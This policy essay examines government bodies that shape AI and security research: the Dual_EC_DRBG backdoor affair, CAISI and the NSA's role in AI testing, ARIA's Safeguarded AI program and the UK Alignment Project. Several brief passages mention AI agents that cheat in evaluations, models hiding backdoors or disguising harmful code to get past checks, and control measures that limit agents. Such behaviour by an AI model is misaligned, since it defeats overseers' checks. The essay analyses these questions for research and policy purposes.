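In June 2006 NIST published a standard containing four ways to generate random numbers, which computers need to make secret keys. The NSA had supplied one of them, Dual_EC_DRBG, which was far slower than the other three.

The suspected weakness involves two published constants, P and Q. The generator combines a secret internal number with Q to produce an output, and with P to produce its next secret number. The constants are points on a mathematical curve, and P equals Q multiplied by some number d. Working out d from P and Q is practically impossible, but whoever chose the constants could have picked d first. That person could multiply one output by d to get the generator's next secret number, then predict everything it produced afterward. The generator discards a small part of each output, so the attacker would also have to guess the missing part, but an ordinary computer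 can try all the possibilities.

NIST had warnings before it published the standard. In 2004 John Kelsey, one of its cryptographers, asked where Q came from. A contributor replied, in emails NIST later released, that the NSA had rejected a more transparent way of choosing Q and that he was not allowed to discuss it publicly. In early 2006 academic cryptographers showed that the generator's output was slightly biased. In August 2007 Dan Shumow and Niels Ferguson of Microsoft demonstrated the possible trapdoor at a conference, but took care not to accuse anyone of planting it. NIST kept the generator. Users could choose their own constants, but products had to use the published ones to get federal certification.

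In September 2013 the New York Times, the Guardian and ProPublica reported that documents leaked by Edward Snowden, a former NSA contractor, described a program costing about $250 million a year whose aims included influencing commercial encryption standards. The Times wrote that internal memos appeared to confirm that the NSA had engineered the weakness found by the Microsoft researchers. Within days NIST advised people to stop using the generator, which it removed from the draft standard in April 2014. Nobody has published d or shown that the NSA used it, so the evidence is strong but circumstantial.

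The weakness also endangered people the NSA had no wish to spy on. Juniper Networks, which makes firewalls, used the generator with its own value of Q. In 2012 intruders changed that value in Juniper's code, which probably let them read customers' encrypted traffic. Juniper did not discover the change until 2015.

### Why NIST took the advice

NIST had a legal duty to consult the NSA, though it could reject the agency's advice. In 1987 Congress gave NIST responsibility for civilian computer security standards, partly to keep military agencies from controlling them, but told it to draw on the NSA's advice. A 2002 law lists the NSA among the agencies NIST must consult.

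That was difficult in practice because the NSA employed far more cryptographers and knew about attacks that nobody had published. A small civilian team that can't check a recommendation has to decide whether to trust the people making it. Experience with the Data Encryption Standard probably made that decision harder, since the NSA's unexplained advice on the cipher's tables had turned out to be good.

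The NSA also had two missions, and a weakness that only it could exploit would seem to serve both. Anyone with enough money for the machine can exploit a short key, but only someone who knew d could use the trapdoor in Dual_EC_DRBG. This made the generator look like a reasonable compromise to the NSA, at least until someone else replaced the constant.

### Whether the reforms held

NIST asked its outside advisory committee to review how it develops cryptographic standards. Seven experts, including the cryptographer Ron Rivest and the internet pioneer Vint Cerf, contributed to the committee's July 2014 report. The committee advised NIST to hire more cryptographers and work more closely with outside researchers, so that it could judge the NSA's advice and reject it when necessary. It also advised NIST to make decisions openly, hold more competitions, and propose changes to the law if the duty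 to consult the NSA hindered its work.

In 2016 NIST adopted a written process that commits it to seek public comment and record the NSA's contributions. Congress left in place NIST's duty to consult the NSA, so the reforms depend mainly on NIST's staff and on outsiders who check their work.

The main test has been NIST's competition for encryption that can resist future quantum computers. NIST considered 69 designs in the first round, and outside researchers found serious faults in some of the leading ones. In 2022, one broke a finalist with a laptop over a weekend, and two others broke a candidate that NIST had selected for further study only weeks earlier. NIST published the first three standards in 2024, and nobody has found a deliberate weakness in them.

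Daniel Bernstein, a cryptographer who had worked on several of the competing designs, sued NIST in 2022 for records of its dealings with the NSA. He argues that the records show more contact than NIST had disclosed. Even so, the reforms seem to have worked reasonably well in cryptography, where hundreds of people can attack a published design without anyone's permission. Outsiders have a much harder time checking an evaluation of an unreleased AI model, because they don't have the model.

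### CAISI's mandate and users

The Federation of American Scientists' *A National Center for Advanced AI Reliability and Security* cites NIST's encryption standards as a model for rigorous AI safety benchmarks. But CAISI, NIST's AI testing center, may find it harder to repeat the success of the open competitions because its mandate has moved from safety in general toward national security.

The Center for AI Standards and Innovation began under President Biden as the US AI Safety Institute. In June 2025 Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, announced its new name and mission. NIST (2025) described it as industry's main government contact for testing and for research on securing commercial AI. Lutnick had promised not to regulate the models, according to ETCentric's *Safety Institute Is Now Center for AI Standards and Innovation*, and the center's duties already included developing evaluations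 with the Defense Department and the intelligence agencies. The institute had set up a national security testing group in November 2024 that included the NSA, so the change was less abrupt than it looks.

NIST's center now has another new name, the *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*, apparently because of an executive order of September 29, 2026. *What is Super Intelligence?* (Friesen, 2024), an explanation of AI that NASA has since revised, cites the order as the reason for adopting "super intelligence" in NASA's communications. The center's duties are much as they were in 2025. It concentrates on "demonstrable risks, such as cybersecurity, biosecurity, and chemical weapons", compares American and foreign models, and writes voluntary guidelines. It is also supposed to guard against burdensome foreign regulation of American technology.

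CAISI relies on developers to let it test their models. PYMNTS's *Tech Giants Open Frontier AI Models to Federal National Security Tests* reports that OpenAI and Anthropic signed agreements in August 2024 and later renegotiated them to fit the new mission. Google, Microsoft and xAI joined in May 2026. By then CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations, some of them on unreleased models, according to Fortune (2026).

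| User | What it wants from CAISI | What it gets |
|---|---|---|
| AI developers | Government testing without regulation | Findings about their own models, which they may ignore |
| The White House | Comparisons of American and Chinese models, and advice during a crisis | Test results and technical meetings |
| Defense and intelligence agencies | Help with evaluation methods | Joint work on tests |
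| Other federal agencies | Ways to judge a model's risks | Benchmarks and guidelines |
| Outside researchers and the public | Published results and methods | Reports on some Chinese models, and guidance on testing |

Other agencies can benefit from CAISI's partnerships. FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (2026) reports on DualChem, a test from Scale AI that should help government agencies judge the risks of using a model for chemistry.

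None of these users has to act on what CAISI finds. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* describes how the government blocked two Anthropic models in 2026 and later let them return. CAISI seems to have tested one of the models only days before it went offline, and CAISI's director held technical meetings with Anthropic and administration officials. But CAISI's results apparently had little influence on the decision, which senior officials and business leaders were fighting over.

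### The NSA's role in AI testing

On June 2, 2026, President Trump gave the NSA a formal role in judging AI models. His order, published in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), calls for a classified process to measure how well models can hack. The NSA's director decides which models are dangerous enough to count as "covered frontier models". Developers may then give the government up to 30 days' access before they release such a model to other trusted partners.

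NIST writes cryptographic standards and must consult the NSA, but under the order the Treasury, the NSA and the government's civilian cybersecurity agency develop the test and must consult NIST. According to Washington Technology's *Trump signs AI executive order after postponement last month* (2026), NIST's role was a late addition, and an earlier draft did not mention NIST's director. The order does not list NIST among those the NSA's director must consult before designating a model.

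There are good reasons to classify parts of a hacking test, since publishing the tasks could show attackers what works and let developers train their models to pass or fail. But secrecy prevents the kind of checking that exposed Dual_EC_DRBG. In Breaking Defense (2026), Christopher Koopman of the Abundance Institute, a technology policy group, objected that a developer can neither see nor contest the benchmark. The developer can't refuse the designation, even though it can decline to hand over its model.

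The NSA also wants to use the models it judges. Defense One's *NSA wants access to ‘all’ AI models, top official says* (2026) reports that the agency was trying out a version of Anthropic's Mythos model to test the defenses of US military networks and to see how well it could find weaknesses in Chinese, Russian, North Korean and Iranian networks. A model that is very good at hacking is a danger to American networks and a valuable tool against foreign ones. The NSA's missions conflict here as they do in cryptography, but here the conflict gives the agency a reason to want early access to a model rather than to weaken a test.

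The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) objects to letting one agency both set the standard and apply it. It proposes adding outside assessors from research centers that don't take money from AI developers, such as MIT's Lincoln Laboratory. These assessors would help catch errors, but the Defense Department sponsors several of the centers, so they would be more independent of industry than of the security agencies. The paper also proposes that NIST publish the criteria for choosing trusted partners, which is closer to the openness the 2014 review recommended.

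### CAISI in late 2026

CAISI has less freedom to publish than NIST's cryptographers do. *‘It feels like early COVID’* (Gold) reports that the White House asked CAISI to delete its May announcement of the new agreements a few days after it was posted, and later told CAISI to stop communicating with the public. In June officials told CAISI to pause its public reports on models while they carried out the president's order, according to a Wall Street Journal report summarized in Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*. Senator Ted Budd, a Republican from North Carolina, supported a role for the NSA but asked the White House to let CAISI keep publishing where possible, arguing that outside researchers and companies build on its findings (Budd, 2026).

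ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press report from November, overstates the change by saying that CAISI has stopped publishing its research. In July, CAISI and Britain's AI Security Institute published a joint assessment of the hacking abilities of Kimi K3, a Chinese model. CAISI has also assessed GLM-5.2, another Chinese model, and NIST is taking comments until February 2027 on CAISI's draft advice for measuring how much AI helps people carry out difficult tasks. CAISI's recent publications are mostly about Chinese models and testing methods, so the public has learned much less about American models.

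CAISI is also small and has had trouble keeping a director. The White House removed Collin Burns, a former Anthropic researcher, after four days in April, and Chris Fall resigned in July. NIST's director is filling in. CAISI has about 30 staff and an annual appropriation of $10 million, plus a temporary loan that brings this year's funding to about $15 million. Two former officials told the Associated Press that the White House had recently asked CAISI's staff to report informally to a White House office. This arrangement could bring CAISI more influence and money, but would also make it harder for the center to publish a result that embarrassed the administration.

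Some officials want to route the testing through the NSA, while others think that CAISI has the right staff and that the NSA's secrecy rules would complicate the work. Representative Lori Trahan wants a civilian agency to oversee AI "where it can be seen and questioned" (Nolan, *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren't happy*, 2026). In June the House Science Committee advanced a bill to establish CAISI in law (Roll Call, *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science*, 2026). The bill would make the center harder to abolish, raise its authorized budget to $20 million, and commission a study of moving it out of NIST. Some lawmakers have considered moving it to the Department of War, which would put its testers in the same department as the NSA.

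### Where the comparison fails

No public evidence shows that the NSA has sabotaged an AI test or standard. The trick behind Dual_EC_DRBG would also be hard to copy, because it depended on a secret number that fit a published formula. The easiest way to weaken an AI test would be to leave something out, which outsiders could notice if they could read the test.

The NSA also has less of an advantage in expertise over CAISI than it had over NIST's cryptographers. Transformer reports that CAISI has some of the strongest technical staff in Washington. The people who know most about a new model work for its developer, which also controls access to it and would prefer a good result. The 2014 committee's advice to have enough expertise to reject an adviser's view therefore applies at least as much to CAISI's dealings with AI developers as to its dealings with the NSA. So far, the most visible pressure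 on CAISI has come from the White House.

Security agencies are more likely to affect which questions CAISI studies. Its mandate includes looking for backdoors and "other covert, malicious behavior" in the AI systems of America's adversaries. Alignment researchers want to know whether any model, including American ones, hides its behavior, but the mandate does not specifically require CAISI to study this. CAISI's staff have some choice in what they study, and they have published research on AI agents that cheat in evaluations, which bears directly on alignment.

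Some evidence suggests that cybersecurity is displacing other subjects at CAISI. In its AI Action Plan, the White House told the center to study whether Chinese models repeat Communist Party propaganda and, where appropriate, to publish the results. The center had reportedly stopped publishing them by August 2026 (Khanna 2026, a letter from a Democratic congressman to the commerce secretary), although it had released its findings on Kimi K3's hacking abilities a few weeks earlier. The administration may have had diplomatic reasons, and nobody has shown that the NSA asked for the change. But a center with about 30 staff can't take on much work for security agencies without giving up something else, and alignment research is easy to postpone when none of its users is demanding it.

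## ARIA's Safeguarded AI program: alignment research with no designated customer

The programs at DARPA, IARPA and NIST all had a security agency as customer or adviser. The British government chose not to give ARIA a customer. In its 2021 policy statement, it said that ministers would not set ARIA's research focus and that the agency would not be tied to one industry or one government department as its "customer". It noted that DARPA's research all broadly serves the Defense Department's objectives, and said that ARIA would differ from DARPA in this respect.

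ARIA still had to find users. The government wanted it to be free to work with several departments. In an example, the government described a hypothetical program manager with £20 million to spend over five years on a flying personal vehicle, which might have commercial, military or security uses but had no committed buyer. At the end of the program, ARIA's staff would offer the intellectual property to companies, invest alongside them or help to start new ones.

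### The debate over ARIA's remit

A month before the policy statement, the House of Commons Science and Technology Committee called the planned agency "a brand in search of a product" and urged ministers to decide what it was for. The government kept the remit open. The law that created ARIA in 2022 requires it only to consider economic growth, scientific innovation and the quality of life in Britain. During the debate on the bill, the Labour opposition tried to make cutting carbon emissions the agency's core mission for its first ten years, but lost the vote.

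The obvious alternative was a defense customer, the part of DARPA's design that Britain was leaving out. The Pentagon had bought many of DARPA's inventions and paid to finish them, and without such a buyer an agency's results could fail to become usable products. But Britain's Ministry of Defence buys far less than the Pentagon, and the government had already promised the ministry at least £6.6 billion over four years for its own research and development. The ministry would also have needed staff able to commission research, which the health department had lacked under Rothschild's plan.

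The government's main argument for an open remit was that early research seldom leads to a single product. AI, quantum computing and robotics can each serve many industries, and a single customer would probably ignore most of those uses. This is a good reason not to let a department choose the subjects, but someone still has to pay to turn a result into something people can use. In practice, the government left that problem to each program's director.

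An open remit also makes influence harder to trace. DARPA works for the US Department of Defense, but ARIA could be responding to a government department, a company or nobody. The government exempted ARIA from freedom of information requests, so outsiders can't demand its correspondence. ARIA must publish an annual report, and the National Audit Office audits it every year, but neither the report nor the audit is likely to show why a program director chose one subject over another.

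### A gatekeeper for AI

Safeguarded AI is ARIA's £59 million program on mathematical guarantees for AI. It began in mid-2024 and should finish at the end of 2027. David Dalrymple, a software engineer known as "davidad", designed it and was its first director. Ammann's *Safeguarded AI*, the program's second thesis, describes the original purpose as showing that advanced AI could do valuable work in safety-critical settings under mathematical guarantees. A successful demonstration was meant to build a consensus that powerful AI should be deployed only through a "gatekeeper", a system that checks what the AI proposes before anything happens in the real world.

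Suppose an electricity company wants AI to balance supply and demand on its network. Under the original plan, people would first write a mathematical model of the network, including how demand, weather and equipment failures might affect it and how uncertain those effects are. They would then write a specification of what counts as safe, for example that the AI must not raise the chance of a blackout by more than one in 100,000 compared with doing nothing.

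Next, an AI system would produce a controller for the network, along with a proof that the controller meets the specification if the model is right. A small, simple program would check the proof. The company could then use the controller without trusting the AI that designed it, because a wrong proof would fail the check. While the controller ran, a monitor would compare the real network with the model, and a backup controller would take over if the two diverged.

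The proof need not look like one in a textbook. One type of certificate gives every possible state of the network a danger score, V, which must meet three conditions:

- V is never negative.
- V is at least 1 in every state that counts as harmful.
- Whatever the current state, the controller keeps the expected value of V at the next step from being higher than its value now.

If all three hold, the chance of ever reaching a harmful state is at most the value of V at the start. A network that starts with a score of 0.00001 has at most a one in 100,000 chance of ever blacking out. Finding a suitable V can be extremely difficult, but checking the conditions is usually much easier, so it makes sense to leave the search to an AI. Mathematicians call such a score a supermartingale, and ARIA funds research on these certificates at the University of Birmingham.

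As in HACMS, a proof is only as good as its specification, and here the model must also be accurate. The risk of error is manageable for an electricity network, which engineers already model in detail, but much less so for a general chatbot. The plan therefore suited AI with a well-defined job, and its influence on other AI depended on whether the demonstration persuaded governments and AI developers.

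Each part of the program's plan had its own teams. ARIA's *Safeguarded AI*, a list of its funded projects and past calls, names energy networks, clinical trials and telecommunications as the intended applications. Nine teams were working on applications by April 2025, according to the University of Oxford's *Oxford researchers awarded ARIA funding to develop safety-first AI* (2025).

| Part of the plan | Expected users | What happened to it |
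|---|---|---|
| Theory: languages for writing models, specifications and proofs | The program's other teams | 22 projects, several of which have closed |
| Software tools for writing and checking proofs | The program's other teams, then anyone | Larger budget and wider scope |
| Machine learning: an AI able to produce controllers and proofs | The applications teams | Canceled in November 2025 |
| Applications in energy, medicine and telecommunications | Companies and public services in those fields | First projects allowed to finish, second phase dropped for cybersecurity |
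| Social and legal research on who decides what is safe | Regulators and the public | Kept in the second thesis |

Few of these users could have acted as a customer in Rothschild's sense. An electricity company could say what it needed from a controller but had no reason to pay for the underlying mathematics. The theorists were writing mainly for other teams in the same program. ARIA was in effect its own customer for the theory, so it could pay for work that had no outside buyer and could also change its mind without outside objection.

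### From machine learning to cybersecurity

ARIA had set aside £18 million, almost a third of the program's budget, for a nonprofit organization to develop the machine learning. It paid up to five teams to spend three and a half months preparing full proposals, but canceled the competition in November 2025, shortly before the proposals were due.

Dalrymple explained the decision in ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025). Every leading model of the previous year had been more capable than he expected, and he now thought that general models would soon learn much of what the nonprofit was supposed to teach them. He told two colleagues that he would probably select no team. ARIA's chief technology officer asked, "What if we just stop it right now?" The chief executive, Ilan Gur, agreed when they called him. A military service that had planned its budget around the machine learning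 work would presumably have delayed or prevented the decision.

ARIA moved the £18 million to the software tools. Dalrymple wanted the tools to cover more than physical systems such as electricity networks. His leading idea for a first demonstration was a firewall with a proof of correctness, which would protect connections between power stations, water systems and air traffic control that once ran over dedicated wires and now run over the internet.

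In early 2026, ARIA dropped the planned second phase of work on physical systems and moved its main effort to cybersecurity, though it let existing projects finish and considered extending a few. Dalrymple became an adviser, and Nora Ammann, who had helped run the program from the start, replaced him as director. Her second thesis, published in May, kept mathematical proof as the method but made "societal resilience" the main goal.

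On May 20, ARIA invited proposals for £20 million of cybersecurity projects. The call, *Safeguarded AI* (2026), asked for software ready for real use, with proofs of its most important security properties. Teams would work in eight-week cycles, with six weeks to build and prove a component, one week for an independent team of hackers to attack it, and one week to review the results and choose a harder target. HACMS had used hackers in much the same way, but in much longer phases.

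By mid-October ARIA had chosen eight projects and raised the budget to £22 million, an average of £2.75 million per project. The projects range from containing AI agents to protecting code on millions of Android devices, according to *Safeguarded AI*, the program's main web page. A second round of applications closed on October 31, according to Innovate UK Business Connect's *ARIA*. The program may be changing leaders again. ARIA listed Ammann as director in mid-October, but by early December its web page listed no director, and it is unclear why.

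### Three explanations for the move

ARIA says that AI progress overtook the old plan. This explains the canceled machine-learning team well, and events have largely supported Dalrymple's forecast. Ammann's letter to a technology society, *From Patching Bugs to Proving Them Gone* (SoTA Letters), describes how researchers used a general-purpose AI with no special training in proofs to rewrite zlib, a widely used compression program. They also proved that decompressing a compressed file always returns the original data. On a 2025 benchmark of more than 12,000 specifications, off-the-shelf models produced verified code for 82% of the tasks in one programming language but only 27% in another.

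But these examples all concern software. The original plan needed an AI that could also prove things about physical systems, and Ammann concedes in the thesis that it may be impractical to find an ordinary proof that a neural network will keep a power grid stable. General models had therefore made part of the nonprofit's job redundant, but not obviously all of it. Progress in AI also doesn't explain why ARIA chose cybersecurity over energy or medicine, since better models should help with those too.

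ARIA gave other reasons for that choice. It had thought developers might keep the most dangerous models from open release, in which case a gatekeeper could have controlled access to them. By early 2026 it considered this hypothesis false. Ammann adds that timely international agreement on gatekeepers had become less likely. If anyone can run a dangerous model without a gatekeeper, it makes sense to strengthen whatever the model might attack. The danger was also growing. According to the May call, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 found 22 vulnerabilities in Firefox in two weeks, 14 of them serious. The old plan was therefore partly redundant and partly, in ARIA's view, no longer achievable.

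Another possibility is that the program moved to a field where it could find adopters. The May call describes adoption by infrastructure operators and other users as the program's "ultimate test of success", and it rules out projects with no plausible route to deployment. ARIA offered to introduce its teams to operators, who would also help write the specifications. Dalrymple had already argued that results come faster in information technology than elsewhere, an important advantage for a program with two years left.

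But a need for better security does not always create demand for proofs, as the slow military adoption of HACMS had shown. ARIA named no operator that had agreed to install anything, and it acknowledged that infrastructure operators are slow to adopt new components because they run old software and must provide constant service. The British government did not announce its £130 million for AI cyber defense until October, five months after ARIA's call (Stan, 2026, *UK AI cyber defence gets £130m in the Chancellor’s £600m+ package*).

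The old applications had some likely users too. HASH, a startup, had interviewed more than 80 people working in pharmaceutical supply chains and was building tools with industrial partners. If ARIA had cared only about adoption, it would have had a reason to continue such projects. The search for adopters seems to have influenced the terms of the cybersecurity call more than the choice of subject.

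The background of ARIA's leaders may also have mattered. Kathleen Fisher, who became chief executive in February 2026, started HACMS at DARPA. ARIA cites that program in the new thesis and the call as evidence that its approach can work. A former DARPA manager could bring methods developed for the military to a civilian agency without a request from the military.

The timing counts against giving Fisher too much credit, though. Dalrymple proposed the firewall in November 2025, while Gur was still in charge. Fisher was then running a cybersecurity initiative at RAND, an American research institute, according to The Cognitive Revolution's *The Great Security Update*. She may have given advice before she arrived, and Dalrymple mentioned her and HACMS when he described the idea. But he and Ammann had their own interest in formal methods, as did most of the researchers they funded, and software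 security was an obvious use of that expertise. Fisher's arrival more likely strengthened the second change, when ARIA dropped the planned work on physical systems.

On the available evidence, AI progress was the main reason ARIA cancelled the machine-learning team. ARIA chose cybersecurity for several reasons, including the growing danger, the short time left and the expertise of the people involved. Its internal papers could show how much each contributed, particularly if they recorded which alternatives staff considered and whether any operator had offered to adopt the results before May 2026. An assessment of the nine applications teams would also help. If those teams had willing users and good results when ARIA dropped physical systems, a search for adopters would be a poor explanation for that decision.

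The program's later decisions may provide some evidence even without the papers. If the program follows AI progress, it should change its targets again as models improve, even when an operator would prefer it to finish the current ones. If it follows adopters, it should abandon a component that nobody will install, even if the proof is impressive. If its leaders' interests matter most, a new program director could change the subject while AI capabilities and potential users stayed much the same.

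### Does the new work serve alignment?

A proof that a web server resists intruders has no effect on what any AI tries to do, so it is not alignment research. It could still reduce harm from a misaligned AI by leaving fewer systems for it to break into, but it would reduce harm from criminals in the same way. ARIA limits its claims to attacks on software and hardware over a connection. It estimates that these account for 30% to 40% of the cost of cyberattacks, with phishing, other deception and compromised suppliers among the remaining causes.

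Some of the suggested targets are much closer to alignment, such as a system that gives each AI agent unforgeable permissions for particular files, tools and network connections. ARIA assumes here that an attacker may have taken over the agent, and says the goal is to limit what the agent can do rather than to make it benign. This is AI control, one of the three subjects of DARPA's AI Forge program, and it should work whether an agent misbehaves because of an attacker or because of its training.

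Another suggestion is to prove that everything an AI produces must pass through a series of checks before it reaches a user or a tool. This would not prove that the checks work. A model that had learned to disguise harmful code might pass all of them. The checks would have to come from other alignment research, such as work on detecting deception.

ARIA has kept some of the program's broader research. Ammann's thesis includes tools to help a few people supervise many AI agents, and social research on how affected people should decide which risks are acceptable, a question largely missing from AI Forge's published challenges. The theory has done less well. ARIA's *Funded projects* shows that at least seven of the 22 projects had closed by September 2026. One was Vanessa Kosoy's work on a mathematical theory of safe learning, arguably the project closest to traditional alignment theory, though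 it may have closed only because its contract ended. ARIA has also moved the whole program from its "Mathematics for Safe AI" research area to "Trust Everything, Everywhere".

The program now depends on alignment more than it contributes to it. Ammann acknowledges that how useful AI agents are for writing proofs will depend on how aligned and reliable they are, and says the program will monitor whether alignment methods keep working as models improve. A proof checker can reject an invalid proof, but it can't detect when a specification written with an AI's help leaves out something important. ARIA supports more direct work on alignment as a backer of Britain's Alignment Project.

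The program also runs some risk of drifting toward capabilities work. Dalrymple expected AI developers to use ARIA's free tools to train their models, because a proof checker gives feedback that a model can't easily cheat. Testing code on a few hundred inputs might miss a shortcut that works only on those inputs, whereas a proof has to cover every input. He called this a "win-win", since models that were better at proofs would make the tools more valuable. Galois, a formal methods company, is using ARIA's money to develop Metron, a benchmark of how well AI can reason about code. Developers could use it to find weaknesses in their models and correct them through training.

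Dalrymple's argument is reasonable, because AI that writes proofs is safer to rely on than AI that writes unproved code. But training a model on proofs may also make it better at mathematics and programming generally, including at finding weaknesses in other people's software. Canceling the machine-learning team increased ARIA's dependence on developers. Under the original plan, a nonprofit that had to meet ARIA's standards for governance and security would have done the training. ARIA now relies mostly on models that companies train for their own purposes, so those companies are both its suppliers and likely users of its tools.

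ARIA's ties to one developer became a public issue in September 2026, when Matt Clifford resigned as the agency's chair because of a role at Anthropic. *Matt Clifford resigns as Aria chair over Anthropic role* (Times Higher Education, 2026) reports that the chair of a parliamentary committee said questions remained about the conflict of interest. MPs wanted to know how the arrangement had been cleared, according to *Matt Clifford quits ARIA* (Stan, 2026). No public evidence connects Clifford to the changes in Safeguarded AI, and ARIA had canceled the machine-learning team ten months before he resigned. But an agency can have close ties to an unofficial customer even if it has no official one, and ARIA's exemption from freedom of information requests makes suspicions about such ties harder to dispel.

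The change has not moved the program much toward defense. ARIA describes infrastructure as essential to both civilian life and national security, and its targets include browsers, operating systems and the software that secures ordinary websites. Work on these would benefit hospitals as well as military networks. ARIA requires its cybersecurity teams to publish their specifications and proofs but lets them keep ownership of the software.

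### Who has adopted anything?

In its account of the program, ARIA names no organization that uses the program's tools or proofs in regular operations. The closest example is HASH, which is building and testing its tools for pharmaceutical supply chains with industrial partners, but ARIA doesn't name the partners or say that any of them uses a tool routinely. ARIA has also stopped expanding the group of applications that includes this work.

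The eight cybersecurity projects have had little time to produce results. ARIA planned for the first teams to start on September 1, so a team that began on time would have completed only one eight-week cycle by early December. All the projects should end by November 2027. If a team has taken no steps toward selling or deploying its software within a year of finishing, ARIA can transfer the commercial rights to someone else or require the team to release the software openly. The most informative evidence on adoption may therefore not be available until late 2028.

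The lack of a designated customer is harder to justify for the software tools. In February 2025, ARIA opened a £14.2 million competition to build them, according to Innovate UK Business Connect's *ARIA*, and their scope has grown since. People who build on free software need someone to fix faults and write documentation long after a research program ends, and Ammann lists this need among the program's unsolved problems. A customer that depended on the tools, such as a military service, might pay for maintenance. ARIA's tools could have thousands of users, but none of them would be responsible for maintaining the tools.

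Ammann compares the task to the Year 2000 problem, when companies and governments repaired a vast amount of software before the date changed, though she admits that AI-assisted hacking is less predictable. That difference matters for adoption because in 1999 everyone responsible for a budget knew the deadline. Without such a deadline, an electricity company that hears about a new proof in 2027 can reasonably agree that the danger is serious and still wait another year.

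## The UK Alignment Project: AI developers as funders and users

AI developers are the natural transition customers for alignment research, even when a government pays for it. A browser maker or a water company could install the software ARIA is paying for, but few organizations could adopt most alignment research that way, because a developer has to apply it while training a model or build it into the system that runs one. A university team with a better way to stop models from deceiving people can test it on a small model or one with public weights, but only OpenAI can put it into ChatGPT.

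The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a research organization within the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, tests the leading AI developers' models. Its Alignment Project gives grants to outside researchers, partly with the developers' money, which makes them funders of alignment research as well as users.

### Who pays

AISI launched the project on July 30, 2025, with a little over £15 million. It received more than 800 applications from 466 institutions in 42 countries. Geoffrey Irving, AISI's chief scientist, wrote that about 100 of them were very promising and that the project needed another £13 million to £17 million to fund them. In February 2026, new partners, including OpenAI and Microsoft, helped add £12 million. UK AISI's *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research* reports that the new total is £27 million and that 60 of the 101 shortlisted proposals won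 grants.

| Company | What it gives | Amount | Other ties |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Money, since February 2026 | $7.5 million (about £5.6 million) | One of its board members advises the project |
| Anthropic | Computing, since the launch | No figure announced | AISI tests its models |
| Amazon Web Services | Cloud computing credits, since the launch | Up to £5 million | Amazon is a large investor in Anthropic |
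| Microsoft | Unspecified support, since February 2026 | No figure announced | A large investor in OpenAI |
| Google DeepMind | Nothing; it is not a partner | None | One of its researchers advises the project, and it has a research agreement with AISI |

The UK government's *AI Security Institute launches international coalition to safeguard AI development* gives the figure for Amazon, and Transformer's *UK launches £15 million AI alignment project* reports that Anthropic was contributing computing resources. The other partners include Britain's main research funding body, the Canadian and Australian AI safety institutes, ARIA, and several philanthropic and venture capital funds.

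OpenAI's contribution is about a fifth of the total. If the whole £27 million went into grants, the sixty projects received an average of about £450,000 each, and OpenAI's money would cover about twelve of them. People outside the coalition can't calculate the developers' combined share without figures for Anthropic and Microsoft.

The project's future is uncertain. In February, the UK government's *OpenAI and Microsoft join UK's international coalition to safeguard AI development* promised a second round of grants that summer. But the fund's web page, UK AISI's *The Alignment Project*, now says a similar program is unlikely in 2026, though AISI still expects to offer other academic grants. Some of AISI's alignment researchers have also joined a new nonprofit, which would presumably make another round harder to run.

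### How AISI chose the projects

Applicants first submitted a short proposal. AISI researchers, called "research sponsors", judged it on relevance, feasibility, innovation, actionability and the team's ability to deliver, and it had to pass on all five. A sponsor then spent three or four weeks helping each shortlisted team improve its plan. The sponsors took no part in the final assessment, which was done by a separate panel of reviewers and then a selection board. This is a sensible precaution, because a sponsor who has spent weeks on a proposal will tend to want it funded.

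AISI also wrote the research agenda, which covered two problems. The first was how to prevent AI systems from carrying out dangerous actions even when they attempt them, and the second was how to design systems that don't attempt them. For these problems, AISI listed questions for particular disciplines, from computational complexity theory to cognitive science, roughly in order from the most theoretical to the most empirical. According to *The Alignment Project by UK AISI*, the institute concentrated on areas it thought the AI safety community underrated. The agenda went into more detail on topics that AISI's own teams and collaborators had worked on, such as debate, a method in which two AI systems argue opposite sides of a question so that a person can judge answers too difficult to check alone.

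This list is very different from AI Forge's, which DARPA drew up with the participation of AI companies and security agencies. A program that followed its customers closely would have included much less theory. In *Advancing independent research on AI alignment*, OpenAI justifies funding it anyway by arguing that today's dominant methods may not work on much more capable systems, so somebody should be studying alternatives that fit no developer's plans.

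The terms of the grants are less favorable to theory. AISI recommended four to six months for projects it funded directly and six to 24 months for the Alignment Project as a whole, so its partners seem to have funded the longer research. One would expect the reverse if only companies were impatient. Researchers are normally paid monthly in arrears, after reporting on milestones, and typically have a monthly call with their sponsor.

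UK AISI's *The Alignment Project Clarification Questions* (2025) states that researchers own what they produce, but that the project receives a free worldwide license it can pass on to others. In principle, the project could let a developer use a result without paying the university that produced it. That would help adoption, and it wouldn't harm anyone else if the work were also public.

Freedom to publish is less certain. When applicants asked whether they would need approval to publish, AISI replied that restrictions would depend on the project and its funding source, and that researchers should check with their funder before releasing results. Startups that took venture capital might face further limits. AI Forge, a military program, makes a stronger commitment on paper because it tells its teams to release their work under an open-source license.

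### What influence the partners have

OpenAI says that its grant does not influence project selection and only increases the number of vetted projects that can be funded. The timing supports this. AISI had published its agenda and reviewed the applications before OpenAI joined, so the company could not have affected which proposals researchers wrote. Anthropic and Amazon were partners from the start and had more opportunity to influence the agenda, but it shows little sign that they did.

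The rules still leave room for influence. UK AISI's *The Alignment Project Application Guidance* allows each funder to score full applications by its own criteria. Under "actionability", it also asks applicants to consider how their research fits the needs of industry or regulators. UK AISI's *Our priority research areas* refers researchers who want more ideas to lists by Google DeepMind, Anthropic and the safety nonprofit Redwood Research. None of this forces anyone to work on a developer's problem, but a researcher who wanted to please a developer could use these lists to choose a topic.

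Canada's contribution shows how a partner can pay for particular projects. CIFAR, a Canadian research organization, committed $1 million. *CIFAR commits $1M to global AI safety initiative* (Brooks, 2026) reports that four Canadian projects would receive up to $165,000 a year each. Amii (2026), an AI institute in Alberta, credits CIFAR's program with funding two of them. A Canadian funder has an obvious reason to support Canadians, and CIFAR was open about it. Outsiders could not tell if OpenAI or Anthropic chose projects in the same way, because AISI has published the list of winners but not who paid for each.

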